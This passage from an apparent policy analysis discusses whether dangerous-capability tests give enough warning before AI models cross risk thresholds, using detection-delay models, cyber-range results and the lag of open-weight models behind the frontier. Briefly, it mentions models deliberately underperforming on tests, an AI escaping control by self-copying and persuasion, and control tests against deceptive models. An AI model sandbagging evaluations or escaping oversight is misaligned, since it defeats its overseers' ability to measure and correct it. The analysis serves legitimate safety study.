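Only tests between the threshold and the model's true level can reveal the crossing. If those tests are few or insensitive, the chance of missing it is close to 100%. If tests detect the crossing at a constant rate k per unit of capability past the threshold, the model gets 1/k units past it, on average, before anyone notices.

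Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a danger scale from 0 to 10, where the threshold is 5 and danger rises by one unit per time step.

| Tests | Chance of never noticing | Average delay if noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive at every level | Close to zero | 0.5 steps |
| A quarter as sensitive at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Sensitive up to level 6, weak above it | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
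| A quarter as sensitive up to level 6, weak above it | 40% | 1.27 steps |
| Either of the last two, with the threshold moved into the weak range | Over 80% | About 1 step |

The fourth row's 1.27 steps look better than the second row's 1.5 only because the average leaves out the crossings that nobody noticed.

These numbers are illustrative, but they can be compared with the warning times above. If one step is one doubling of the time horizon, a delay of 1.5 steps lasts 5.4 months at METR's current rate, half the 10.8 months it would last at the original rate. Faster progress shortens the delay in months, but the model is just as far past the threshold when somebody notices.

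In this mathematical model, frequent testing helps if the suite has sensitive tests between the previous system's level and the new one's. Only those tests give new information, because a test keeps giving the same result once a system has reached the test's level. Evaluators who test rarely also learn little about how danger grows with general ability, because they see only a few large steps.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators who test only near the frontier choose their next tests from estimates that are already too low, so their errors build up. If they test only at a distant threshold, they see no trend before models reach it and may cut their spending because nothing seems to be happening. Starting late also costs more, since evaluators have less time to build the same sensitivity.

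New tests have to be well beyond current models' abilities because models improve while the tests are being built. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April, the AI Security Institute (AISI) built a series of harder ranges, and models solved the hardest of them the first time AISI used it. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 2.6-fold during the five months it takes to build such a range. For the range to stay useful for a year after that, its tasks would have to be about 26 times as long as those models can complete when work begins. Evaluators can reduce the problem by building several levels of difficulty in parallel, but they would have to pay for tests that every current model fails.

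The formula is less reliable when real tests share a weakness, because it assumes their results are independent. Real tests often have the same token limit, prompts and software, so one mistake can affect all of them. The suite that misses a crossing just under 10% of the time, or about 8% by the formula, would miss about 27% of the time if there were also a one-in-five chance that a shared flaw made every test useless. A system that deliberately underperformed would have the same effect as a shared flaw.

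Bova and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Real tests do give false alarms, and the worst risks may come from combinations of abilities that don't fit on one scale. They also looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, but could not readily work out sensitivities from them. The formula is useful for comparing ways to spend a testing budget, but nobody can yet use it to calculate the chance that a particular developer will miss a crossing.

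### The case that warning is enough

The philosopher Will MacAskill has defended a version of the view that gradual progress gives people warning, in response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the book, a fictional AI uses several dangerous abilities to take over the world. Critics of this story argue that such abilities are unlikely to arrive with little notice, because models have improved gradually so far. MacAskill accepts that events could still move very fast, over months to years.

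The declared threshold crossings partly support this view, because earlier models showed signs before each one. But those signs rarely indicated how large the next step would be, which a developer needs to know to choose a margin.

In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip advises policymakers to "watch the slope of the curve" and not to worry about whether a model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. At METR's current rate, horizons grow from 12 hours to 16 in only about a month and a half. Errors in the slope matter much more. The forecast that relied on the trend since 2019 was 14 months late for tasks that take a working week.

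Developers can also set thresholds low. Lowering a threshold by a factor of four adds a margin of two doublings, enough to make up for one release that is two doublings ahead of the trend. In Bova and colleagues' calculations, a lower threshold also leaves more tests above it, so a crossing is harder to miss. But lower thresholds cause more false alarms, so developers would have to restrict models that turn out to be harmless. That is hard to justify when competitors don't do the same, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own in every such case.

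OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its framework "has already guided us through other capability transitions," citing the biology safeguards it had described in June 2025. Its response to Astra's test results included delaying the release and planning tests with government agencies. It also included monitors that read the model's written reasoning during training, testing and other agentic use, and that alert security staff to high-risk activity.

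This is good evidence that testing can lead to action before release. However, OpenAI could respond within days mainly because it had published its thresholds in December 2023 and had already planned what to do if a model approached them. OpenAI had time to write that plan because progress was gradual, but it had very little notice of the crossing. A developer without such a plan would have had to make one in four weeks or delay its release for longer.

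### When steady progress has a sudden effect

Even if scores rise steadily and everyone watches them, the effects of AI can change abruptly once it passes some human or defensive level. Chess is the standard example. Engines have gained roughly 50 points a year since 1985 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later could expect to lose 90%. The expected score for a player who is Δ points ahead is

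1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

so going from 90% to 10% takes a change of about 760 points. At exactly 50 points a year, that is 15 years instead of ten. In either case, the engines' ratings rose fairly steadily while the result of a typical game reversed.

Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, makes a similar point about horses. Engineers improved the steam engine for two centuries after its invention around 1700, with little effect on horses for most of that time. Between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. An owner has little reason to replace a horse until engines are clearly better, and then has little reason to keep it.

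Programming is a more recent case. In early 2025, AI tools slowed down the experienced developers in METR's study. By the end of the year, programmers were excited about agents that could do much of their work. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the time horizon doubled about two and a half times, which is fast but not a break in the trend.

The same could happen with cyber-attacks if models become able to get past the protections most organisations have. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution of Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If attacks come to cost less than they bring in, many attackers could start using AI at around the same time.

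These examples show that effects can change faster than scores, but they don't show that the change will be too fast to handle. Chess and horses both took a decade or more. METR's success curves also suggest a fairly slow transition for broad abilities. On those curves, the time for success on tasks of a fixed length to go from 10% to 90% is

d × log₂(81) / β

where β is the steepness of the curve. With GPT-5's value of about 0.8 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, that comes to roughly 28 months.

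A single ability can change much faster than this average. OpenAI's models, for example, went from no successes on Zero Energy to a perfect score in about two months. The argument for sudden effects is therefore stronger for harms that depend on one narrow ability than for those that depend on a wide range of work. Unlike horses, defenders can also respond to a new threat.

Some harms may require several abilities at once. For example, an AI that escaped human control might need to copy itself, persuade people and do AI research. If these abilities arrive at different times, people can study the first ones while the last is missing. But the longer the last one takes, the stronger the others will be when it arrives, so a system could still become dangerous within one generation. Neither side has much evidence about how closely together such abilities will appear.

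### Warnings that people don't act on

Early warnings have not always led to prompt action. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how developers justified releases by showing that their models could not do dangerous things, which was becoming harder to show. LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, came out in July 2024. By September, o1-preview was scoring 75% on correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79% scored by human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that such "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

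That prediction was right for biological weapons. Within months, first Anthropic and then OpenAI could no longer rule out that a new model gave significant help with them, and both added stronger protections. But METR's Lawrence Chan had said that developers were "not at all" ready for the kind of testing they would need next. These tests check whether safety measures would stop a model that is assumed to be capable of harm. In one version, people play an AI trying to defeat those measures. OpenAI did not call for structured safety arguments during frontier training until September 2026, more than a year and a half later.

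Bova and colleagues describe how a company can fail to act even when its tests work. Staff may dismiss an early alarm as a false positive, especially when a deadline is close, and then work to justify the dismissal. A company may also report a model's risk only after applying safeguards, which makes the model look safe even if the safeguards are new and unproven.

Outside the AI companies, preparation depends on organisations that had neglected security long before AI-powered attacks were possible. "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap," said Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). In *Cyber chief* (2026), also from November, the NCSC said it expected AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and called for urgent investment.

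Software makers and the British government have responded to the warnings. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had since issued security fixes at a record rate. In October, the British government announced defensive measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

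However, only about three months passed between the June warning and the start of a marked rise in attacks. Martin found no comparable rise by late September, but in November the NCSC reported one that had begun in September. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. If so, defenders gain less from a period of warning than attackers gain from the same period of access.

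### How soon open models catch up

A developer can delay a model or restrict who uses it, but these measures protect society only until someone releases a similar model without them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones therefore limits how long everyone else has to prepare.

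AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate comes from two Chinese models. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on AISI's single-skill cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months after Opus 4.5, matched it on the single-skill tasks but did much worse on The Last Ones.

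Open models are also cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than estimated. The estimate covers only cyber-attack, and it doesn't show whether open models will match the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, thought in June that open models could soon reach that level.

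If the same lag applies to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open model would match its cyber skills between January and April 2027. Defenders would have roughly five to eight months to prepare, counting from OpenAI's first public notice in August. AISI calls the lag a preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a similar model without safeguards. This gives defenders an advantage, but organisations are unlikely to replace decades of neglected systems in that time.

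The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). By then GPT-6 Astra had been public for almost three months. According to KBY Technologies' summary, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC expects comparable abilities to reach open models during 2027 and considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. It asks organisations to disconnect whatever doesn't need to be on the internet, replace old systems that they can't repair or monitor, and install security fixes "within hours (rather than days)".

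The agency thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. But it did not take the test results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks, which helps only organisations that have someone watching for them.
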